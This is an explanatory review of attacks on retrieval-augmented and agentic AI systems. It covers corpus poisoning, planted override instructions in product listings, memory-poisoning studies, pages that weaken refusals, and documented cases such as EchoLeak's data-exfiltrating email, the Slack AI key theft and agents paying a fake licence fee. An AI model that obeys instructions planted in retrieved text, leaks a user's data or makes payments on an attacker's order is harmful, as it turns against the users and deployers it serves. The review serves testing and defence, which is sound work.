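*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) tests agents on 830 difficult research questions using a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents, in which people have labelled the evidence for each question. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, and 35.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model. It answered 93.5% correctly when it was given all the labelled evidence instead of having to search. From the BM25 score alone, a reader might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't reason through the questions.

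Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of the questions when it had all the evidence, about 10 points fewer than GPT-4.1. With the better retriever, it answered only 10.4%, 25 points fewer than GPT-4.1. Much of that 25-point gap probably came from how Qwen3-32B used the search tool, since it searched less than once per question on average, while GPT-4.1 searched about nine times.

The final score also depends on how much of each retrieved document reaches the generator. The search tool in this test returned only the first 512 tokens of each document. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same retriever. Newer models would score higher than these 2025 models, but their final scores would still combine the effects of the retriever, the generator and the step between them.

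Better retrieval can come with worse answers. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) increased the number of retrieved passages from two to five on 500 questions about Wikipedia. The system found the right source 83.4% of the time, up from 72.6%, but its share of exactly correct answers fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. The generator was a small Flan-T5 model, and the pipeline cut off the model's input at 512 tokens, so a current model might not show the same decline. With the smallest chunks, splitting and filtering the documents also removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions before any search took place, so no retriever could have found them.

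*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether retrieval or generation caused a wrong answer. If the retrieved documents lack the necessary evidence, retrieval failed. If they contain it but the answer departs from them, generation failed. If neither is true, a person should check the case. On 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes, the rule identified the right cause 91% of the time.

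The rule works better for accidental errors than for attacks. If the generator receives both the official manual and a false document, and its answer closely follows the false one, applying the rule may reveal no fault in either stage, because the evidence was retrieved and the answer is faithful to a retrieved document. Retrievers often return both kinds of document when attackers plant false ones. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, found that a retriever combining keyword and semantic search returned both a genuine relevant document and a planted one in its top ten results for about 55% of queries.

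Reading the record of a failed run doesn't reliably reveal which step went wrong when the agent has searched several times. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) introduced faults at a known step and let the agent continue. When the fault was at the second or third step, a language model that read the record and a method that repaired one step at a time each found the faulty step in only 25–48% of failures. Both had the correct answer to the question, which a deployer wouldn't normally have. The samples were small (36 and 21 failed runs).

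### Three checkpoints for an attacked document

A tester who knows which document an attacker has altered can record where that document goes. *Can It Reach the Generator?*, the May 2026 paper by Yin and colleagues, uses three indicators:

- **Retrieval survival:** the attacked document enters the retriever's top 10, which go to the reranker.
- **Reranking exposure:** it enters the reranker's top 5, which go to the generator.
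- **Generation success:** its product appears among the generator's top 3 recommendations.

Success at each stage requires success at the one before. If $R$, $E$ and $G$ stand for the three events, the final success rate is therefore

$$P(G)=P(R)\times P(E\mid R)\times P(G\mid E)$$

The second and third factors are conditional rates, which count only the documents that passed the previous stage. An earlier paper, *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), split attack success into entry to the top k and success after entry, but gave no separate figure for reranking.

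Many studies of planted instructions skip the retrieval stage. In a frozen-context test, researchers place the attacked document among the candidates by hand. Chang and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which the user asks the agent to respond to the latest email and that email contains the planted text. Such tests measure what a model does with an attacked document once it is in the context, but they can't show how often it would be retrieved.

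An end-to-end test puts the altered document in the corpus, re-indexes it and runs the whole pipeline. Re-indexing matters because the text an attacker adds to a document also changes its vector, which may affect whether the retriever returns it.

Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on Amazon product search. They used 200 queries with BM25 and 200 with a conventional embedding model, BGE-large, with 55 queries in both sets. For each query, they altered the listing of a product that the reranker had placed tenth, which would not have reached the generator without an attack.

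The team ran seven published attacks. One adds a fixed override instruction and requires no access to the system. Three use a language model to write and revise the added text, and the other three require access to the target model's weights. Qwen3-8B served as both the listwise reranker and the generator. The frozen test kept the same reranker and generator but skipped retrieval, so it was already stricter than earlier tests that also skipped reranking.

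### Where the override instruction failed

With the embedding-based retriever, the fixed override instruction succeeded for 46.0% of queries in the frozen test and 17.5% in the end-to-end test. Of the 200 altered listings in the end-to-end test, the retriever returned 136. The reranker passed 51 of those 136 (37.5%) to the generator, which recommended 35 of the 51 (68.6%).

| Stage | Frozen: share of all queries | Frozen: share of those left | End to end: share of all queries | End to end: share of those left |
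|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever's top 10 | 100% by design | 100% by design | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Reranker's top 5 | 73.5% | 73.5% | 25.5% | 37.5% |
| Generator's top 3 | 46.0% | 62.6% | 17.5% | 68.6% |

The generator was no harder to influence in the end-to-end test, so the whole reduction came from the two earlier stages. The generator recommended 68.6% of the attacked products it received in that test, compared with 62.6% in the frozen test. That difference could easily be chance, because it received only 51 attacked products in the end-to-end test.

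The most likely explanation is that the override instruction dilutes the listing's relevance. The instruction adds nothing about the product, but the retriever encodes the whole listing as one vector. This can move the vector away from queries about the product, so the first stage often drops instructions that the reranker would have followed. BM25 dropped even more of these listings, keeping 50.5%. Dilution could also explain this, because BM25 gives matching words less weight in longer documents.

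Yin and colleagues did not compare the override instruction with harmless text of the same length, so their results can't show whether it matters that the added text is an instruction. Sung and colleagues made such a comparison with documents planted to match a query. On a medical collection, these documents reduced an older semantic retriever's accuracy less when they also contained attack text, and less still when they contained ordinary text of the same length instead. Unrelated text of any kind therefore seems able to weaken a planted document's match, though the effect can be very small. With a compact BGE embedding model, attack text reduced the share of queries with a planted document in the top ten from 100% to 98.8%.

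Lost documents explain only part of the drop at the reranker. If the reranker had promoted the surviving products at the same rate as in the frozen test, 0.68 × 0.735 = 50% of all the attacked products would have reached the generator, about twice as many as did. The position of the surviving products in the reranker's input may have contributed to the drop. The frozen test always put the attacked product tenth, which favours the attacker. When the team moved the same products from sixth to tenth, the share that the reranker placed in its top three rose from 31% to 66%. In the end-to-end test, a surviving product could be anywhere in the ten. The surviving products may also have differed from the lost ones, and the paper does not separate these explanations.

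The low final rate depends heavily on the retriever. If a deployer kept the same generator but used a retriever that kept every altered listing, and the two conditional rates stayed the same, the attack would succeed 0.375 × 0.686 = 26% of the time instead of 17.5%.

### An attack that did better end to end

The strongest attack in the end-to-end test, CORE-Reason, used text written by a language model. With the embedding-based retriever, 98.5% of its documents passed retrieval, 72.5% reached the generator and 59.0% succeeded. Its frozen success rate was 54.5%.

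| Attack | Frozen success | Survives retrieval | Reaches the generator | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override instruction | 46.0% | 68.0% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| CORE-Reason (written by a model) | 54.5% | 98.5% | 72.5% | 59.0% |
| CORE-Review (written by a model) | 58.5% | 95.0% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| TAP (written by a model) | 56.5% | 87.0% | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| Three attacks that need the weights | 0.5–2.5% | 75.5–79.5% | 3.5–6.5% | 1.0–1.5% |

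CORE-Reason's text stayed relevant to the query, so the retriever was unlikely to drop it and often ranked it higher than the original listing. The 4.5-point gain is only nine queries out of 200, but there was also a gain with BM25 (48.0% end to end versus 44.5% frozen). With the embedding-based retriever, the gain was larger when the attacked product started in sixth place instead of tenth, with CORE-Reason succeeding 75.5% of the time end to end and 55.0% in the frozen test.

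A frozen test therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the risk, and it can also misrank attacks. CORE-Reason came third in the frozen test, behind CORE-Review and TAP, but was clearly the most successful when the whole pipeline ran.

Yin and colleagues' results suggest that frozen tests can either overstate or understate how well these attacks work. For products that started tenth, the average success rate of the seven attacks fell from 31.5% to 24.0% with the embedding-based retriever. For products that started sixth, the average rose slightly, from 31.4% to 34.1%. Yin and colleagues conclude that frozen tests substantially overstate the attacks' success, but the results for products that started sixth don't support this.

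The paper also reports that the three attacks requiring access to weights collapse before they reach the generator. Their end-to-end success rates are tiny, but for products that started tenth, none exceeded 2.5% in the frozen test either, so there was very little success for retrieval to remove.

All these figures come from one domain and one model family. The team chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable, and they tuned the weight-based attacks against it. The pipeline does not rewrite queries, though agents often do this before they search. The listings contain only titles and bullet-point descriptions, while a real shop could also rank by reviews and sales, which are harder for an attacker to fake.

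The products also aren't a typical sample, because the team balanced them across four levels of relevance. Half were either irrelevant to the query or only complemented what the shopper wanted. The 17.5% success rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the 68.6% conditional rate, based on 51 products, has a margin of about 13 points.

For instruction-following retrievers, the largest gap is that the queries included no conditions such as "only official documentation". The experiment therefore did not test whether such an instruction would remove more or fewer of the attacked documents.

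### A six-part test for a retrieval system

No published study covers every way retrieval can go wrong. The sequence below is a new proposal that combines published measures, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The first test measures the system as it stands, the next four each change one part of its input, and the sixth runs everything together.

| Test | What the tester changes | What to record | What it isolates |
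|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean retrieval | Nothing | nDCG@10, and the share of relevant documents that the next stage receives | Ordinary search quality |
| 2. Changed instructions | Only the instruction | p-MRR, and whether excluded documents leave the shortlist | Instruction-following, apart from topic matching |
| 3. Harmful requests | Only the request | How often a matching harmful passage enters the top five | What the retriever returns before a generator can refuse |
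| 4. Planted documents | Only the corpus | How often a planted document enters the top k, and whether genuine evidence remains | Entry through the retriever |
| 5. Reranker injection | The text of one candidate in a fixed list | Attack success rate and loss of nDCG@10 | The reranker's response to planted text |
| 6. Full pipeline | The corpus, with every stage running | All three checkpoints and the final answer | How the stages combine |

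Testing should start with clean retrieval, because a retriever that finds very little can look safe in most of the later tests. The tester should use a saved copy of the corpus, since results from a live index or the web may change between runs. This test should also include imperfect queries. Li and colleagues found that misspellings lowered nDCG@10 on MS MARCO by about 42% for Contriever, but by only 6–12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE.

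In the second test, the tester runs the same query with different instructions. FollowIR's measure, p-MRR, doesn't show whether newly excluded documents still reach the generator, so the tester has to count any that do separately. Pairs of opposite instructions, like those in Wu and Zhang's test, are also useful.

The third test should use a separate copy of the corpus with harmful test passages added. It also needs a matching set of harmless requests, since a retriever that does badly on both harmful and harmless requests is merely weak. BehnamGhader and colleagues' results suggest using harmful passages written by both people and models, because a retriever may favour model-written text regardless of its content.

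Tests with planted documents should cover at least an attacker who knows the exact query and one who knows only its subject. *ProGRank* (2026) separately measures the share of queries for which any planted passage enters the top k and the share of planted passages that enter it. Sung and colleagues record both whether planted passages are retrieved and whether genuine evidence remains, so each query has four possible outcomes.

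Their results on a set of scientific claims show what a tester would miss by recording only whether a planted document reached the top ten. At least one did for every query, whether there was one planted document per query or five. But increasing the number from one to five reduced the share of queries with genuine evidence in the top ten from 64.7% to 54.7%, and reduced nDCG@10 from 0.328 to 0.183.

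The fifth test uses a frozen context to measure the reranker without interference from retrieval. The tester should record both measures from Yin and colleagues' February study, attack success rate and loss of nDCG@10, because an attack can succeed without lowering nDCG@10 if the attacked passage is as relevant as the one it displaces. The tester should also try the attacked document at several places in the list. In the May study, moving it from sixth to tenth made the reranker more likely to promote it but made the generator less likely to recommend it when there was no reranker.

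For the full pipeline, the tester should record the three checkpoints and compare the answers with those from a clean corpus. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, run each question on both a clean and a poisoned corpus, with and without a defence in each case. The clean runs show how often the attacker's answer appears without poisoning. Dahal and Xiong also rerun the generator with the planted passages removed from its input. If the attacker's answer disappears, it depended on those passages.

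Scoring the final answer needs care, because an answer can mention a false claim in order to reject it. On 100 questions with one planted passage each, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 60 responses without a defence and in 60 with one, so the defence appeared useless. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the claim, it counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. Yin and colleagues' third indicator also searches for text, in this case the product's title. This is less of a problem in a list of three recommendations, but the indicator could still count a product that the generator warned against.

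Trials in which the planted text never reached the agent need a separate label, because otherwise a failed search would count as evidence that the agent can resist planted instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for agents, marks a trial "Absent" if the planted text appears nowhere in the agent's record. If the fifth test shows that the reranker readily follows planted instructions but few attacks succeed in the sixth, the retriever is probably providing much of the protection. The deployer should then repeat the fourth and sixth tests whenever the retriever, the chunking or the corpus changes substantially.

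## What changes when an agent runs its own searches?

In a system that searches once, the user's question determines what the retriever looks for. A research agent works in a loop: it writes a query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query or to stop and answer. If $Q$ is the user's question and $h_t$ is everything the agent has read after $t$ searches, the next query is

$$q_{t+1}=\text{agent}(Q,h_t)$$

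and the documents it returns become part of $h_{t+1}$. One bad selection can therefore affect every later query, the decision to stop and whatever the agent does at the end.

### One wrong turn in three searches

Suppose the developer asks her agent why a database query is slow and tells it to use only official documentation.

1. The agent searches for causes of slow queries. The retriever misses the condition and ranks a forum post first, which blames fragmented indexes.
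2. The agent searches for index fragmentation, and the retriever returns the official manual's page on rebuilding indexes.
3. The agent searches for how to schedule a rebuild, finds clear official instructions and stops.

The agent then recommends a nightly rebuild, or sets one up if it has permission. But the real problem is a missing index, which the manual explains on a page the agent never looked for. Only the first search went wrong. The other two returned the right page for their queries, so they would pass a test that scores each search separately. The answer also cites only official pages.

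The loop also gives a planted document more chances to be retrieved. If each search retrieves it with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent searches does is $1-(1-p)^n$. GPT-4.1 averaged about nine searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, and with $p=0.05$, nine searches give a probability of 37%. The true figure would usually be lower because an agent's queries resemble one another. More searches also retrieve more genuine evidence, so the loop can help or hurt.

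### Misled by evidence, or obeying an order

An agent is misled when it accepts selected evidence and reasons from it, as in the example. It obeys an injected instruction when it carries out an order it finds in a document, which Chang and colleagues' email test measured. The retriever's supplier can also mislead an agent. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) found that a tampered retriever could degrade an agent's answers even though the corpus was unchanged.

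*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two failures directly. The agent researched 20 kinds of consumer product in an offline collection of invented products and reviews. It searched in three rounds, then named a top pick. It ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3, with reasoning mode off. Without an attack, it always chose the best product.

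The attacker could add three pages but did not know the agent's queries. One version of the pages only praised the attacker's product, and a second also included an order to recommend it. A third contained no order but promoted a made-up measure of quality on which the product did well. The table shows how often the agent made the attacker's product its top pick, based on 100 runs per figure.

| Attacker's three pages | Many genuine pages on the product type | Few genuine pages |
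|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0% | 6% |
| Praise and an order | 5% | 1% |
| A made-up measure of quality | 16% | 28% |

Adding an order to the praise made no reliable difference. The agent read these pages in every run but sided with the other sources, which disagreed with them. The made-up measure worked better, probably because no other source contradicted it. The agent then searched for the measure by name in 72% of runs with many genuine pages and 88% of runs with few.

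Those later searches may have mattered less than this suggests. In 82% of runs where few genuine pages existed, the agent found the attacker's pages about the measure in its first round of searching, before it could have changed its queries. When Luo and colleagues limited two of the models to a single round, the attacker's product came first in 5 of 80 runs instead of 10. That fits the idea that repeated searching strengthens the attack, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

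Agents that searched for the measure also weren't always misled by it. When there were few genuine pages, Qwen chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek chose it in 7.5%, even though DeepSeek mentioned the measure in every report.

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents searching the live web followed injected instructions and repeated misinformation. They added one unreliable site to the results of the first search and left later searches alone. When GPT-4.1-mini answered from a single search, it followed injected instructions in 88.9% of trials and repeated misinformation in 96.7%. In a research design that splits up the question, searches several times and reviews its findings, the rates were 9.4% and 77.2%. The intermediate steps may remove injected instructions more often than misinformation, though the study did not test this.

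GPT-4.1-mini dates from 2025, but the newer models in Luo's study also resist planted orders better than misleading evidence. Rerankers, by contrast, followed planted orders in most trials. A ranking prompt requires a single judgement on a few passages, so little else in the prompt competes with a planted order.

None of these agents used an instruction-following retriever. An agent with one could write a new instruction as well as a new query before each search, so a misleading page might also change what the retriever treats as relevant. No published study appears to have tested this.

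### When the agent decides to stop

In the developer's example, a fourth search might have found the missing index. Dong and colleagues tested whether more searches help by limiting GPT-4.1-mini to three, six or nine. When the model could stop early, the unreliable site succeeded in about 74% of trials under all three limits. When the model had to use every search, the rate fell to 49.9% with three, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine.

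Even at the lowest of these rates, one bad page produced the attacker's outcome more than a third of the time, although nine searches with five genuine results each can return up to 45 genuine pages. The test also favoured further searching, because the bad site appeared only once. If an attacker can place something in the results of every search, more searching could strengthen the false claim. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which this raised attack success considerably.

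A document's arrival time seems to matter more than its rank. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents false but credible-looking documents on 100 tasks and counted how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion. The documents contained no injected instructions, so the study measures only whether agents are misled. Across two open-source agents, each run with three models, one false document raised the average endorsement rate from 0% to 54.7%.

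In a separate test, the rate was 40.5% when the false documents entered before the research began, 44.2% when they entered partway through, and 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. Documents that enter late leave the agent no time to find evidence against them. They are also among the last things the model reads before writing, which could also raise the rate. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

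Placing the false documents at the front or the back of the search results changed the rate by less than two points. For an agent that reads everything it retrieves, whether a false document is retrieved may matter much more than where it ranks. That would make nDCG@10, which depends heavily on rank, a poor measure of the risk.

The three models that ran the agents could recognise these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access, including those three, had each classified as misleading. Checking a document is apparently easier when it is the whole task than when the document is one of many sources. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The team had to supply the documents as local files, so the result does not show whether the product's own search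 would have found them.

### Relevant pages can weaken refusals

A page can also change an agent's behaviour without misleading it or giving it an order. *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, published in May 2026, controlled which web page an agent received and measured how the page affected the agent's refusals. The pages were real and unaltered, and no attacker was involved, so the experiment doesn't measure either of the two failures above.

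The study paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 web pages. A model rated each page's relevance to the request from 1 to 5, and its stance from 1 (actively discourages the behaviour) to 5 (enables it). Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fetched the given page and then responded to the request. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page the agent received | Average harmfulness of the response |
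|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off topic | 1.72 |
| On topic, strongly discouraging | 2.25 |
| On topic, three intermediate stances | 2.71–2.73 |
| On topic, enabling | 2.91 |

The score averaged 2.66 across all on-topic pages, and the share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with an on-topic one. Off-topic pages had almost no effect, so the increase depends on relevance, which retrievers are built to maximise.

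Most surprisingly, discouraging pages, which argued against the behaviour, also raised the score. They raised it by 0.45 points, about 40% of the 1.11-point rise from enabling pages. The paper describes the 0.45-point rise as a 25% increase, but that percentage depends on the scale starting at 1 instead of 0, so the difference in points is easier to interpret. The score rose for seven of the eight models, and for five of them the rise was statistically reliable.

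The proposed explanation, which An and colleagues suggested, is that text on the topic prompts the model to recall harmful details from its training. Two findings support this. Many of the details in the responses did not appear on the page, and masking the topic's keywords restored refusals. If the explanation is right, a retriever could perfectly follow a deployer's instruction to return only safety warnings, and the model could still give more harmful answers than it would with no retrieval.

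The order of events also mattered. The average fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model fetched the page for a harmless request and received the harmful request in the next turn. The paper attributes this drop to "commitment bias", meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. The extra turn alone doesn't explain the drop, because adding a harmless turn without moving the fetch produced only about 35% of it.

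Closed models showed the same effects on a smaller scale. Discouraging pages raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. The effect of timing reversed for DeepSeek-V3. All of these models are now old.

In each run, the agent fetched one page that the prompt specified, so the study doesn't show what happens over a series of searches. When given only the harmful request and a search tool, 10 of 11 models searched on at least 5% of requests instead of refusing outright, which shows that some agents would search without being told to.

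### Memory is a second corpus

Many agents save notes on past tasks and retrieve them in later sessions. This memory works like a second corpus that the agent writes as well as searches. If the agent saves a note based on a misleading page, the page can affect many later answers instead of just one, even when it is no longer in the agent's context.

Early attacks assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. AgentPoison (2024), for example, required the attacker to put records directly into the agent's memory, an assumption that *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls impractical. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could add false records just by sending queries, provided that all users share one memory. On shopping, medical-records and question-answering agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the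 attack stored its false records 98.2% of the time and changed the agent's reasoning on another user's query 76.8% of the time. In the medical case, the agent could answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. The attack works because the agent treats a false record as an example of how to do the task. Separate memories for each user would block the attack unless the attacker took over an account.

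Newer tests assume only that the agent reads something an attacker wrote, such as an email or a web page. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. To measure both failures, they planted some texts that ordered the agent to remember something and others that presented a false fact as ordinary information. The last column is the product of the two rates before it.

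| Agent and planted text | Stored in memory | Affected a later session, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, order | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8% |
| OpenClaw, false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Hermes, order | 42.7% | 86.3% | 37% |
| Hermes, false fact | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27% |

Hermes stores information more freely than OpenClaw and loads its saved memory into every new session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search, so a stored note can go unused. Dash and colleagues asked follow-up questions related to the planted text, which made retrieval more likely than in everyday use. In the email, Slack and web tasks, they also gave the agent the text directly instead of having it fetch the text with a tool.

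Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a planted instruction through longer sequences of work. In the main test, an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna completed 3 to 35 tasks in a row, and the instruction appeared once, in a tool result during the first task. The team repeated this with five memory systems and counted how often the agent carried out the instruction in later tasks, so the study measures obedience. These are the results for instructions that the team had not tuned to the memory system:

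| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Obeyed, share of later tasks | Obeyed at least once, share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

How often the agent obeyed depended mostly on how often each system retrieved the instruction. In the first four systems, the agent obeyed in 23–24% of the tasks where the instruction was retrieved. Graphiti stored the instruction nearly every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had saved the full text, but its search returned short facts that omitted the instruction.

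Memory also has a feedback loop. An agent that obeys a stored instruction may record what it did, creating another note that contains the instruction. Depending on the system, in 18–40% of the later tasks where planted material came back, at least some of it came from notes the agent had written or rewritten after the first note.

Harmless notes compete with the planted one for retrieval, as genuine documents do in an ordinary corpus. In a version of their test with tasks from several domains, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never obeyed the planted instruction in a later task. With Memora, the agent still obeyed it at least once in 45.2% of sequences.

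## What has been documented in deployed systems?

Researchers have planted text that reached the language models inside several widely used AI products, and ordinary companies and criminals have tried to do the same for gain. The public accounts contain much less information about retrieval, and none of the cases described here pinpoints an instruction-following retriever or reranker as the part that failed.

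The cases fall into three groups. Some are attacks seen in use on the web or in email, which show what people attempt but not that the attempts work. In others, researchers made a live product fail, with no known victim. The rest are scenarios constructed to explain a risk. Press coverage often doesn't distinguish these groups, so for each case it helps to ask who planted the text, what selected it and whether it harmed anyone.

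### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a company's email, files, internal websites and chat history to answer employees' questions. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, disclosed that an outsider could extract confidential data from Copilot by sending an employee an email. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of an attack on Copilot through an email that the targeted employee never had to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material, and the language model followed the email's instructions. The answer then caused the employee's browser to send data from Copilot's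 context to the attacker's server. The attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on external links and a browser rule limiting which sites the page could contact.

Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack. The employee didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask a suitable question, and the retriever had to return the email. Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it searched by embeddings, so the team couldn't tune the email to the retriever as Chang and colleagues did in their experiments. The team instead wrote an email that covered many common workplace subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

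Ravia doesn't report how often this happened, but he writes that an email tailored to the questions one target is likely to ask has a relatively poor retrieval rate. That fits the laboratory finding that a single planted document can match only a narrow range of queries.

The retriever probably just matched similar text, while the generator followed the instructions. Outsiders can't be sure, because if Copilot had a reranker built on a language model, the reranker would have processed the instructions too.

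Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public vulnerability record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) dates from 11 June. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The demonstration was about secrecy, although Ravia describes a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity". Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as low.

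SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited EchoLeak and users did not need to take any action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation. EchoLeak is therefore a serious weakness that has been demonstrated but not seen in a real attack.

### Slack AI: a message in an empty channel

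An earlier disclosure, about Slack AI, ended in a disagreement about whether anything had gone wrong. Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed how one member of a workspace could steal a secret from another member's private channel. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* uses the example of an API key, a code that gives a program access to a service.

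The attacker posted instructions in a public channel that had no other members. When the victim asked Slack AI for their own key, the search returned both the victim's private message and the attacker's public one. The model followed the planted instructions and answered with a link that would send the key to the attacker if the victim clicked it. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required a click and an account in the workspace.

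PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, and that members can search public channels they haven't joined, which it called "intended behavior". PromptArmor's timeline doesn't cover anything after that reply.

Slack's reply fairly describes the search. The victim had permission to read the attacker's message, and the message was relevant to the question, so the retriever may have worked as Slack intended even though it delivered an attack to the generator. PromptArmor objected that a stranger's text and a private secret ended up in the same prompt, where the model could combine them.

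The victim would also have had trouble finding the cause. In this demonstration, Slack AI retrieved the attacker's message but cited only the victim's private message, and the attacker's message wasn't on the first page of ordinary search results. In a second demonstration, where the planted text produced a phishing link, Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor describes the citations as fairly random.

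On the day of the report, Slack AI also began to use uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor considered it highly likely that a planted file would also work, but had not tested this because it did its testing before the change.

### ChatGPT search: hidden text and Bing results

In December 2024 *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT's new search feature on a fake page of product reviews. When the page contained a hidden request for a positive rating, ChatGPT rated the product positively despite the negative reviews on the page, according to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* reports that OpenAI did not comment on the specific case. These second-hand accounts are evidence of how ChatGPT handled the page, but they don't establish that an ordinary search would have selected it.

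*OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), a disclosure by the security company Tenable, has more to do with how sources are selected. It explains that ChatGPT ran a keyword search in Bing for the user's query and gathered a couple of sources from it. An attacker would therefore need a page that Bing had indexed and ranked highly for the query, so the usual ways of manipulating search engines would also work against ChatGPT. Tenable found that it could get instructions into ChatGPT's results by planting them in a page written for the user's search.

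Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024. OpenAI acknowledged it in January but had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory on 24 March 2025. Tenable rated the risk medium. The advisory names no victims and does not report how often ChatGPT chose the page or changed its answer.

### Promotional links that write to memory

The best evidence of people using these methods outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional notes in AI assistants' memories in 60 days of email traffic. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including a security vendor.

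The companies put the prompts behind links and website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, which combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it.

The user's click put this text directly into the assistant, without a retriever selecting it. The text arrived where the user's own words normally go, so an assistant that distrusts only outside documents might trust it. Retrieval could matter later if the assistant saved the text and retrieved it in another conversation, as agents did in the laboratory studies of memory.

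Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many succeeded. The count covers only links that appeared in email, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is on the web. Effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. The company says its protections include prompt filtering, separation of user instructions from outside content, and settings for viewing and deleting memories. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business that invests its reserves in cryptocurrency and collapses, are hypothetical.

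### Two web campaigns aimed at agents

Criminals have also published web pages with instructions for AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in July 2026, describes two such campaigns. In both, the attackers used conventional search manipulation to make their pages easier to find.

In one campaign, attackers imitated the documentation of a Python library and used hidden text to tell agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The visible page offered human developers the same licence. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each of which pointed to a similar site.

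Zscaler's researchers built their own agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it with 26 language models. Four models made the payment: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran the test in a sandbox without real money and set no spending limit. A deployer who requires approval for payments would face a smaller risk.

The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount this scam requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. The campaign was real, but there is no confirmed case of an agent paying.

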